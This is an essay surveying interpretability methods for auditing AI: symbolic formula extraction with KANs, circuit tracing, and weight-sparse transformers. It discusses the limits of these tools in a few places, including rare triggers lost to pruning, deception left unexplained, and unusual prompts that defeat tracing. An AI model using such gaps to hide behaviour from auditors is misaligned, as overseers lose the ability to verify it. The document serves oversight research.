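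Some failures came from noise, which put a few wrong entries into a table. These errors prevented the search from finding an exact formula, though a person could have discounted them. In other tasks, such as finding which of two digits is more frequent, the network stored information as continuous quantities, so there were no separate states to label. Michaud and colleagues expect both problems to be solvable and say that many tasks failed only narrowly. They may be right about small networks, but Tegmark and Omohundro describe the inner workings of language models as "far too messy" for easy verification. They offer this as a reason to translate a network into code first, but the messiness also makes that translation difficult.

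Some critics doubt that proofs would settle much even when the code is available. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that a proof about a real system depends on current physics and might become irrelevant when physics changes. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) list bounding the error from treating a physical device as a computation as an open problem. In the meantime, they would start with narrower guarantees that they consider easy to specify, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Guaranteed Safe AI seminars' *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI* advertises methods for certifying somewhat broader properties, including secure code generation. But a rule about Astra's scope would still need a definition of permission, which better proof methods do not supply.

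### Replacing parts of a network

A developer who cannot translate a whole network into formulas might still translate part of it. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes software that does this for any component the user chooses. The software uses PySR to run symbolic distillation on the component, then replaces the component with the formulas the user picks. The rest of the network can continue training to make up for the errors this introduces.

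Symbolic distillation normally gives an auditor a formula that stands in for the system. In this method, the formula is part of the running system, so anything the auditor proves about the formula holds exactly for that part. Tan and colleagues have applied the method to as many as seven layers of a language model, with some loss of prediction quality.

A formula should be easier to find in parts than all at once. Suppose that a particle's acceleration depends on one function that gives the force between two particles and another that turns the total force into acceleration, and that finding either function means searching a million candidates. Searching for both together would involve a trillion pairs, but searching for each separately would involve only two million candidates. A network designed with a separate component for each function makes the separate searches possible.

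One objection is that a network with one readable part is still mostly unreadable. A formula such as 0.3u² − v helps little if nobody knows what the activations u and v represent, and a forbidden action may originate elsewhere in the network. During further training, the other parts change to compensate, so what the auditor knew about them may no longer be true.

A supporter can answer that the developer chooses which part to replace. In the particle network, the inputs to the force component are physical quantities with familiar names. If a developer built an assistant with a single component that determined whether an action needed the user's permission, a formula for that component would be useful even if the rest of the system stayed opaque. It is far from clear that any language model now in use has such a component.

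### Testing tools on networks with known formulas

Any form of replacement changes the system that people use, and a developer may not accept that. The auditor then has to rely on tools that interpret the existing network, and would like to know how often those tools are wrong. Measuring their error rate requires networks whose correct interpretation is already known.

Tegmark and Omohundro call for a database of problems, each pairing a verified program with a network trained on its output. A tool would have to recover the program, or an equivalent one, from the network. But a network trained on lists sorted by Quicksort may have learned to sort in some other way, so the database would give graders the correct output for each input but not necessarily the network's method.

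*KAN 2.0* (2024) contains a small example of how methods can diverge. The formula for relativistic mass is

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

and the researchers gave two KANs some extra inputs, including β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²), so that the answer was simply m₀γ. The networks differed only in their random seed. One used γ as intended. The other also relied on β, which is possible because γ is close to 1 + β²/2 at low speeds, and ended up with an extra connection and a larger error.

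A compiler avoids the problem by building the network directly from the formula. The compiler in *KAN 2.0* first turns the formula into a tree of operations, as PySR does. It then moves every variable to the first layer, adding connections that pass numbers along unchanged, and merges the copies of each variable. The compiler worked on all 120 equations in the Feynman collection. Michaud and colleagues cite a related tool, David Lindner and colleagues' Tracr, which converts ordinary code into a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

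An auditor could use a set of compiled networks to estimate an interpretability tool's error rate. If the tool recovered the correct steps in only 90 of 120 networks, she would know not to treat its result on a new network as settled, and she could check whether the 30 failures had something in common.

However, compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a tool that does well on them might do badly on trained networks. The *KAN 2.0* compiler, for instance, produces no redundant connections. Its users can widen or deepen the compiled network, slightly disturb the new connections and train it further, which should make it more realistic. But the longer it trains, the less certain anyone can be that it still follows the original formula. Bad test results would therefore be the most informative, because there is little reason to trust a tool on a language model if it cannot find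 the formula in a network built from that formula.

A tool is harder to judge when nobody has the right answer, as a study of symbolic regression itself shows. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) examined a transformer that takes in data points and writes a formula for them one symbol at a time. They looked for the circuit behind each symbol, the set of connected parts that produce it. To switch a part off, they replaced its activation with an average over 1,000 equations, which removes information about the current equation. They then used an evolutionary search to look for the smallest set of parts that could still produce the symbol with everything else switched off.

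For the sine, the search found a circuit of 57 parts. With only these parts working, the model ranked the sine among its top three choices every time it should have, and with only these parts switched off, it never did.

Van Breda and Acar found 28 circuits, 13 of which met three conditions: the circuit alone performed nearly as well as the full model, the model did badly without it, and every part was needed. The circuits were hardly compact, covering between 40% and 78% of the model, and identifying the parts that matter doesn't show what they calculate. The circuit for the logarithm also varied from 47 to 84 parts, depending on how the researchers switched parts off and scored the outcome.

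Van Breda and Acar also used the circuits to check two other tools, probing and direct logit attribution. Probing trains a small classifier to read information from a part's activations. It usually did somewhat better on parts inside the circuits than on parts outside, but the difference was rarely statistically significant. Direct logit attribution ranks parts by the effect of switching off each one alone. When they restored parts in that order for the sine, the first 50 brought no improvement. This is useful evidence against both tools, but the circuits were themselves the output of a third tool. On a compiled network, the researchers could have checked all three tools against the known mechanism.

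### What the toolmakers claim

Most people who build these tools have aims other than AI oversight. *KAN 2.0* is about science, and its compiler lets scientists put a known equation into a network before training it on data. The paper warns that formulas are not always necessary or feasible, and that systems in chemistry and biology are often too complex for them. Tan and colleagues want to discover physical laws, interpret models and make language models run faster. Van Breda and Acar say in their impact statement that their work has no societal consequences that they need to highlight.

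When Panczyk and colleagues write about safety, they mean the safety of nuclear plants and similar industries, where American regulators have asked for AI whose workings people can follow. The talk *Symbolic Regression, Sparsification, and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* is listed on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is a major subject, but its abstract covers only interpretability and the search for compact expressions. The speaker, listed as Fabian, is probably the KAN co-author Fabian Ruehle. A very similar talk, *Structure-Induced Interpretability in Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Ruhle, 2025), presents the networks as an aid to scientific discovery.

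Tegmark is the clear exception. He co-wrote the original KAN paper with its first author, Ziming Liu, and others, and he and Liu both worked on MIPS. Michaud and colleagues state that their ultimate goal is "provably safe AI systems". So two of the KAN researchers do claim that readable rules extracted from networks could matter for AI safety, but their claim is about computer programs, and the networks that MIPS translates are not KANs.

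## The case that readable formulas exist only where a compact law exists

Most of the readable formulas described so far come from physics, mathematics and engineering, where people had some reason to expect a short rule before they trained a network. Skeptics think the short rule explains the success. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers can extract a readable formula from a network only if a short expression in the available variables comes close to what the network has learned.
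2. Physics and neighboring sciences supply many tasks for which such an expression exists.
3. Language and open-ended action, such as doing a programmer's job, do not.

So the success of KANs on scientific data gives little reason to expect a readable formula for a language model, though the argument doesn't rule out other ways of understanding one.

A readable formula needs a short expression almost by definition, but whether one exists depends heavily on the available variables. In the relativistic-mass example from *KAN 2.0*, adding the input γ, which already contains the square root, reduces the KAN from two layers and five connections to one layer and two connections. So when people say a task has no short formula, they can only mean that it has none in the variables tried so far.

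Even a very short law does not guarantee a short extracted formula. In a simpler version of the electron problem, the exact boundary between the two kinds of state is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ are settings of the material. Liu and colleagues restricted the program to linear and quadratic functions and got

1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0,

which classifies about 99% of the data correctly. Dividing by 21.06 gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 plus four small terms, so a reader who knows the law can find it in there. A reader who doesn't know it has to guess which terms to drop.

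### Why physics has short formulas

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, ask how a network with a few million parameters can tell cats from dogs when there are 256^1,000,000 possible million-pixel greyscale images. They argue that the data people care about come from processes with simple descriptions. They write the negative logarithm of a dataset's probability as a polynomial and ask how many coefficients it needs.

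One of their examples is a series of n air pressures recorded by a microphone. If the polynomial has no terms above the second degree, it has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, which is 501,501 for a thousand readings. If each reading interacts only with its immediate neighbors, the number falls to 2n, or 2,000. If the rules are also the same at every moment, only three remain, however long the recording is.

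Physics offers reasons to expect all of these simplifications. Things directly affect only what is near them, many laws are the same at every place and time, and most polynomials that physicists use have degrees between 2 and 4. Lin and colleagues count only 32 parameters in the standard model of particle physics.

This simplicity is easily lost. Lin and colleagues point out that if some variables of a very simple system go unrecorded, the distribution of the rest generally becomes quite complicated. If people observe arbitrary functions of the variables instead of the variables themselves, the result is generally "a mess". Text seems to have both problems. What someone writes about a dog depends on the dog, what the writer knows and who the intended reader is. The text leaves out most of this, and words are a very indirect measurement of all of it.

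Producing data also differs from interpreting them. The process that turns a cat into an image may have a simple description, but a classifier has to work backwards from the image. Lin and colleagues say it makes no sense to speak of polynomials in a variable whose value is "cat". *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects to their emphasis on these grounds, arguing that the functions worth explaining are those that recognize dog-sized objects from pixel-sized inputs, not simply functions with low polynomial order.

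Lin and colleagues expect text, drawings and music to be more complex than simple physical systems, but much more like natural data than like random functions. That seems right, but it leaves an enormous range of possible complexity.

### Counting short formulas

A system that takes 20 yes-or-no inputs can receive 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations of them. If it gives a yes-or-no answer to each combination, there are 2^(2^20) functions it could compute. A notation with 32 symbols, or 5 bits per symbol, allows 2^500 strings of 100 symbols, many of which are nonsense or duplicates. At most one function in 2^1,048,076 therefore has a formula of that length. Giving every function its own formula would require strings of about 210,000 symbols, which is about as long as a list of all the answers encoded in the same symbols.

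Tolerating errors hardly helps. If a formula only has to agree with a function on 90% of inputs, each formula matches at most about 2^492,000 functions, and all 2^500 formulas together still match a negligible share of the possible functions.

This count shows that short formulas are too rare to expect without a reason, but it does not show that any particular function lacks one. The functions in physics textbooks have short formulas despite their rarity. The tasks a small network learns are also exceptions, in a sense. A network with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^160,000 settings, so it cannot represent most functions of 20 inputs either, and any task it learns must be far from random. Locality and symmetry are reasons to expect short formulas in physics, but it is hard to name anything comparable for language.

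A different calculation starts from how much a language model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence 704 bits. The sequences contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Morris and colleagues measured how many bits a model's predictions save when used to compress the data. As the dataset grew, the saving leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

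At that rate, a full model with a billion parameters holds 3.6 billion bits, and at 5 bits per symbol an exact formula for it needs at least 720 million symbols. Reading them at one per second without a break would take almost 23 years. The formula has to be this long because anyone who had it could use it in place of the model to compress the random data. If the formula took up less space than it saved, the formula and the compressed data together would be shorter than the original data, which is impossible except by a very unlikely coincidence.

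Each parameter normally takes at least 16 bits to store, so writing out all the constants of a billion-parameter model would take 16 billion bits. Algebra could shorten this by a factor of 4.4 at most. Some of the precision seems unnecessary, since Morris and colleagues found that doubling it from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The figure of 720 million is an extrapolation, because the models in this experiment had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The number of bits per parameter also varies between experiments. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds about 2 for synthetic facts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4, and a test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78. Even the lowest figure would mean a formula of 157 million symbols, which is still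 too long for a person to read.

More importantly, these models contain a lot of noise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual samples until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn general patterns. Those patterns also take up space, but they may have a shorter description than the parameters that encode them, and an experiment on random sequences can't show how much shorter. For a model trained on text, the calculation therefore doesn't set a minimum length for an exact formula. It only makes a very short one seem unlikely, because such models also store many facts.

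An auditor rarely needs an exact formula. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. An auditor looking for deception does not need facts such as the birthplaces of minor politicians. But a formula short enough to omit such facts could also omit a rare trigger, as pruning can.

### What the KAN researchers concede

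Liu and colleagues, who developed KANs, have not claimed that formulas will work for language. They prove that a KAN with cubic pieces and G segments per curve can approximate a function with an error of at most C/G⁴, so doubling the number of segments cuts the bound to a sixteenth, regardless of how many inputs there are. But the proof assumes that the function has a representation with smooth curves, and the constant C depends on the function and may grow with the number of inputs. Liu and colleagues leave open whether such representations exist for general tasks such as language modeling, and whether training would find them.

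They are still optimistic, and expect functions in "daily life", as well as in science, to be smooth and simply built. They argue that machine learning could not generalize if its tasks had no structure. This is a fair argument that structure exists, but it does not show that the structure is simple enough to write on a page.

*KAN 2.0* concedes that formulas are often out of reach in chemistry and biology. It suggests that scientists in these fields may be satisfied with knowing which inputs matter, or whether a function splits into separate modules, as in g(x₁) + h(x₂). AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, has had great success, but scientists have learned nothing new from it about the forces between atoms. *KAN 2.0* supposes that AlphaFold must have uncovered important physics that remains hidden inside it. A skeptic could reply that the network may contain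 a vast number of useful regularities but no short law.

The author's note on the software's PyPI page, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs)*, addresses language models most directly. The author, evidently Ziming Liu, writes that the question he gets most often is whether KANs will be the next generation of language models, and that he has no good intuition about this. He designed KANs with small examples from mathematics and physics in mind. He says interpretability "can mean wildly different things" for language models and for science, so it is hard to apply the paper's conclusions to language models. He is also curious about where KANs fail, because this would help to locate their limits.

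### KANs outside science

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) later looked for those limits in *KAN or MLP*, comparing KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. Matching matters because, by their count, a KAN connection with five segments and cubic pieces has 11 parameters, while a connection in an ordinary network has one. The results depended heavily on the type of task.

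| Task | Datasets | Which network did better |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting known formulas | 8 | KAN on 7 with equal parameters; roughly even with equal computation |
| Standard machine-learning datasets | 8 | Ordinary network on 6, KAN on 1, about even on 1 |
| Images | 8 | Ordinary network on all 8 |
| Audio | 2 | Ordinary network on both |
| Text classification | 2 | Ordinary network on 1, no consistent winner on the other |

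The compact-law argument predicts this pattern, though the experiments measured accuracy, not readability. Yu and colleagues traced the KANs' advantage to their adjustable spline curves. Ordinary networks given the same curves matched or beat KANs on every formula task, but improved little on images. Splines are good at imitating smooth one-variable functions, so it makes sense that they help most when the target consists of such functions.

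KANs also forgot more of their earlier training than ordinary networks did. The original paper had reported that KANs could learn a one-dimensional function piece by piece without losing the earlier pieces. Yu and colleagues ran a similar test with images of handwritten digits, training networks on 0 to 2, then on 3 to 5, then on 6 to 9. With about 400,000 parameters, the KAN finished with 95% accuracy on the last group and 0% on the other two. The ordinary network finished with 88% on the last group and 74% and 65% on the earlier ones.

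These were small, simple networks, so the results are weak evidence about KANs as components of larger designs. They also don't show what happens when someone tries to turn a KAN for such a task into a formula. *Exploring the Limitations of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Classification* (2024) describes such an attempt and reports that accuracy unavoidably suffered, even after considerable effort to find suitable functions. The conversion also took developers a lot of manual work.

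A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which are small ordinary networks that process each token separately. The feed-forward blocks are the obvious place to use KANs in a language model, and several groups have made this replacement. UCSC OSPO's *Midterm Report* (2025), from an open-source program in Santa Cruz, describes a version of the small language model SmolLM2 built entirely on KANs as competitive on language benchmarks, but this is the project's own account of its progress.

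*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) makes a more careful comparison of several kinds of feed-forward block on BLiMP, a test of grammar, and EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world. The KANs and the ordinary blocks differed by less than one point, and the ranges over ten random seeds overlapped. The one robust difference on the main grammar test reversed on a supplementary test. So KANs seem not to harm a small language model's performance, but they don't clearly improve it.

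The same study measured every learned curve in a small model, not just a few hand-picked ones, and found them smooth, with a fairly simple common structure. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace the curves with named functions. But their inputs are activations deep inside the model, so the names would help little until someone worked out what those activations represent.

Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, come closest to reading formulas from a language model. Their KAN layers consist of polynomials, so the formulas are there from the start. On TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, their model had almost the same prediction error as a version of GPT-2 with more parameters. They used another tool to find identifiable features in the model's activations, then traced these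 features back to the polynomials that produce them. In a case study, they identified the polynomials that process sentiment and altered them to change the model's outputs.

That would be useful to an auditor, but it falls short of a law of sentiment. Adler and colleagues needed the other tool to tell that a polynomial had to do with sentiment, because the algebra alone does not show it. A model of simple stories is also much easier to analyze than one that writes software.

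### Behavior built from simple parts

Supporters of formulas can accept that a language model as a whole has no short formula and still hope to find short formulas for its parts. Some of what a language model does clearly follows a compact law. Morris and colleagues note that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. Other abilities might consist of many parts that each follow a compact law.

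Lin and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Complex structures often arise through a series of simpler steps. In their example from cosmology, about ten numbers describe the basic properties of the universe. These determine the statistics of its early ripples in density (about 10⁴ numbers), which determine the pattern of the microwave background (10⁸). That pattern determines the sky maps at different frequencies (10⁹), which determine a satellite's measurements (10¹²). Nobody would find a readable formula from the measurements alone, but each step has a fairly simple description. Lin and colleagues also prove that one can work backwards from the measurements one step at a time, so a network that infers the ten numbers can have a similar series of parts.

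Researchers call a function compositionally sparse if it is built from smaller functions of a few variables each. The doctoral thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) treats compositionality and locality as the two key principles for explaining deep learning.

A compact law can make a function's description much shorter. Suppose a system combines 20 yes-or-no inputs two at a time in a fixed order. This takes 19 combinations, each of which follows one of 16 possible rules, such as "and" or "or". Choosing among 16 rules takes 4 bits, so 76 bits specify the whole function, whereas a typical function of 20 such inputs takes more than a million bits.

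Yet a function with 19 simple parts has a short formula, so it is no counterexample to the skeptics' argument. The reply matters only for systems with an extremely large number of parts, each of which has a short formula. Dividing 720 million symbols into formulas of 100 symbols each would produce 7.2 million formulas, and an auditor who spent one minute on each would need almost 14 years of nonstop reading. A computer could do much of the reading, but she would first have to know what the inputs to each formula stand for and which formulas bear on her question. Most of the auditor's work would therefore remain even if composition proved the skeptics wrong about the parts.

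A system may also follow simple laws on a coarse scale and complicated ones in detail. Engineers describe flowing water with the Navier–Stokes equations, without tracking individual molecules. Lin and colleagues explain that the complicated terms in a physical description tend to become negligible when one observes only large-scale quantities.

Large language models do obey some laws of this kind, and Morris and colleagues found one. They wanted to predict how well an outsider can tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. They score this from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for complete success, and fit

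score = ½(1 + c₁σ(c₂(r + c₃))),

where σ is a standard S-shaped curve, r is the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity, and the three constants come from experiments. (The published formula has r upside down, but their predictions only come out with the size of the dataset on top.) They then trained larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets chosen to give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. For the largest model, the actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. A model with 124 million parameters fit less well, with 0.66 where the formula predicted 0.75.

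This readable formula describes a language model, and it works without anyone understanding the model's parameters. For current models, which train on at least a hundred tokens per parameter, it predicts that an outsider can do no better than guess. A developer could cite it to support a claim about typical training texts. But because it describes an average, it could not support a claim that the model will never reveal a particular person's medical record.

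## What mechanistic interpretability aims at instead

Mechanistic interpretability starts from questions such as why a model gave one particular answer, which an average does not explain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. The explanation may be a diagram or a few sentences of plain English, so the behavior doesn't have to follow a compact law.

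Researchers usually start by looking for features, which are directions or patterns in a network's activity that stand for something identifiable. They then trace the circuit that connects these features and test it by changing some of them and watching what happens to the output.

### Finding features

Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron belongs to many patterns. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described superposition as the challenge his team at Anthropic was focusing on, with the problem of scale still to be addressed.

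To separate the patterns, researchers train a sparse dictionary, a second network that rewrites the model's activations in terms of a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a kind called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates a transformer's feed-forward blocks. At each layer it takes the model's activations x and computes

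a = J(Wx),

where W is a matrix of learned weights and J sets every value below a threshold to zero. The numbers in a are the activations of that layer's features. The transcoder then tries to reproduce each block's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. Training minimizes

(squared reconstruction error) + λ Σᵢ tanh(c·dᵢ·aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is the size of its output weights, and the researchers choose λ and c. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second term comes close to counting the active features. It does much the same job as the penalties that make a KAN rely on a few large curves.

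The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, has 30 million features. About 235 of them are active on a typical token. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and checking which output tokens it makes more likely. The label is a human judgment, and they say their labels are usually too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

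### Tracing a circuit

Swapping the feed-forward blocks for the transcoder gives a replacement model. In tests on an 18-layer model, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts that the original got wrong and those where it was more than 80% confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text would be.)

A replacement that is wrong half the time would be an unreliable basis for explanation. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms equal to the difference between the original block's output and the transcoder's. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at the values recorded from the original. The corrected version then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence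 that the two work in the same way.

With attention fixed, a feature s with activation aₛ directly contributes aₛw to the input of feature t, where w is the weight of the connection from s to t. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contribute 3. If the only other contribution is −1, the input to t is 2. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those with little influence on the output, and researchers group similar features by hand.

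Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence that calls for the capital of the state Dallas is in. The model correctly answers "Austin", but it might have done so either by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by memorizing a similar sentence. The graph contains a two-step path in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also contains a shortcut that leads more directly from Dallas to Austin.

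The researchers then tested the two-step route in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

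### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they admit this is hard to quantify. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the failures come from holding attention patterns fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to it because it also followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traces the answer back to the letter B but omits the step in which the model selects 1945. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen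 and colleagues, 2025) has since added an account of attention patterns to the graphs.

Other failures come from the error terms, which have no interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. They suspect the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike its training text. This is a problem for auditors because people who want to get around a model's safeguards tend to write unusual prompts.

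The graphs also become less reliable across more layers. When the researchers disturbed the corrected replacement and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer.

### Circuits and formulas compared

| | Formula extraction | Circuit tracing |
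|---|---|---|
| Object explained | What a network computes from its inputs and, in a KAN, the steps it takes | The steps behind one behavior of a model |
| Unit of explanation | A named function of one or more variables | A feature, with a label that people give it |
| Form of the output | An equation | A graph with a written commentary |
| Test of correctness | Error on data not used for fitting | Whether changing a feature has the predicted effects |
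| Coverage | All inputs for which the formula fits the network | One prompt, or a group of similar prompts |
| Left unexplained | Deviations from the formula, and the meaning of any internal variables | Error terms, much of attention, and features whose absence matters |

The two approaches overlap more than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues place KANs within mechanistic interpretability, in the branch where researchers design networks to be readable instead of analyzing existing ones. Michaud and Tegmark, who worked on translating networks into code, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with many others. Circuit tracing can also supply feature labels, which formulas lack, as an attempt to identify what the variables inside a language model represent.

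Several criticisms of formulas apply about equally to circuits. A replacement model is a surrogate, as a fitted formula can be, and it has the same risk of diverging from the original model. Human judgment also shapes the result in both cases, since KAN users get neater formulas when they expect a ratio of polynomials, and researchers get neater graphs when they group features by hand.

Features also change with the settings, much as extracted formulas do. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Larger dictionaries produced narrower features, so two auditors using dictionaries of different sizes could describe the same model in different terms.

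Rare behavior is a problem here too. KAN pruning can delete a node that matters on one input in a thousand, and a dictionary may lack a feature for a concept that rarely appears in its training text. The concept then ends up in the error terms. This is perhaps less dangerous than a pruned node, because a researcher can tell from large error terms that something is missing.

The compact-law objection applies only partly to mechanistic interpretability. The Dallas graph can be short even if no short rule describes language, because it leaves out nearly everything else the model can do. That also means it covers very little. An auditor with the formula exp(sin(πx) + y²) can rule out forbidden outputs for a whole range of inputs, which no collection of single-prompt graphs would allow.

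### Training for readable circuits

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to combining the two approaches. The OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. As with a KAN, the network is made readable during training, but the result is a wiring diagram instead of a formula.

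They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still reached a set level of performance. They deleted each part by fixing its activation at its average over the training data. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

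One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the second signal determines the closing mark.

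A circuit for lists is more instructive, because it led the researchers to inputs that the model gets wrong. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding tokens, so the result is proportional to

(number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens).

A later attention head checks whether the fraction of tokens that are opening brackets is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens scores 0.10, a flat list of the same length with one scores 0.05, and the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, its score drops to 0.05, and the model closes it as though it were flat.

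Gao and colleagues found this failure in both the full model and the pruned circuit. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Long lists also triggered the first error in ordinary models of similar ability. These results are a strong demonstration of how an auditor could learn which inputs trigger an error, although the error is a missing bracket and the models are tiny.

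Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser without changing its total number of parameters increased its prediction error. Making the models larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both readability and performance, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect such models ever to match the leading models.

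The worked examples are also favorable. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, then analyzed each by hand in about a day. The parts of the list circuit have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt they could have traced it without knowing the task in advance. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), is more encouraging about the rest of the network. It reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

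To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest building a bridged model for one narrow but important area, such as deception, to avoid having to explain everything else.

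### The dispute over aims

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject most of this program. They argue that language models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behavior comes from vast numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no more reason to explain a model from its neurons upward. The parameters of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a kilobyte long, about a billion times shorter. Such an explanation would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

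This is close to the skeptics' case against formulas. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. The inefficiency of sparse models fits their view that complexity makes networks powerful. But the argument from length is strongest against a single short account of a whole model, and weaker against an account of how a model closes a string, which can be both short and nearly complete.

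Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. They describe a popular method for showing which parts of an image a network relies on, which gave nearly the same results after researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A DeepMind team needed months to find the neurons behind one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those neurons worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent". That was already too harsh in May 2025. Their list omits the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published seven weeks earlier, and the Dallas experiment changed a commercial model's answer as the graph had predicted.

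They instead recommend representation engineering, which finds a pattern across many neurons for a property such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens that pattern. This may well be more practical. But a single pattern for honesty also greatly simplifies whatever the model does, and it is hard to see why it would capture unusual cases any better than a circuit.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a more moderate position. Sparse dictionaries had disappointed his team, doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. The team recommends trying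 the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

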